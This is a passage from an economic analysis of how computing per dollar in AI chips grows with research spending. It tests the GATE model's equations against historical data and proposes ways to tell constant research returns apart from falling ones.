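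Economists could tell the three apart by plotting the logarithm of computing per dollar against the logarithm of cumulative research. The slope of the line is r. If the return dropped to a lower constant, the line would kink once and then run straight. If the return kept falling, the line would keep bending. Davidson's returns of 7.1 before 2008 and 4.3 afterwards fit both patterns, because two periods are too few to distinguish them. Estimates for graphics chips over several shorter periods, using the same number format and excluding manufacturers' margins, would be more informative.

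Ordinary processors have improved more slowly than AI chips since 2005, even though they use much more energy on overhead and are therefore further from the energy limit. An energy limit should slow the chips closest to it first, so it is a poor explanation for the slowdown in ordinary processors, even if it eventually stops AI chips from improving.

Another test is to run GATE's equation backwards. GATE begins in 2025 and does not cover earlier years, but if its equation describes how chips improve, it should roughly fit those years too. At 28 percent a year, computing per dollar rose about 200-fold between 2006 and 2025. If research spending grew 5.4 percent a year, GATE's default values imply that computing per dollar was growing 52 percent a year in 2006, or 36 percent without the ceiling. Exponents that match a return of 5.2 give 27.5 percent, which fits the fairly steady growth in Epoch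 AI's data much better.

If research keeps growing at its old rate, new data will only slowly show which of these versions is right. After ten years of 5.4 percent growth in research, chips would be about 16 times as good with a constant return of 5.2 and 10 times as good with GATE's default values. A change in Nvidia's profit margin could mask much of that difference. A long surge in research would be a better test. After eight years of 17 percent growth in spending, the versions in the earlier table range from 23 to 55 percent annual growth in computing per dollar, and pricing alone could not mask a gap that wide for long.
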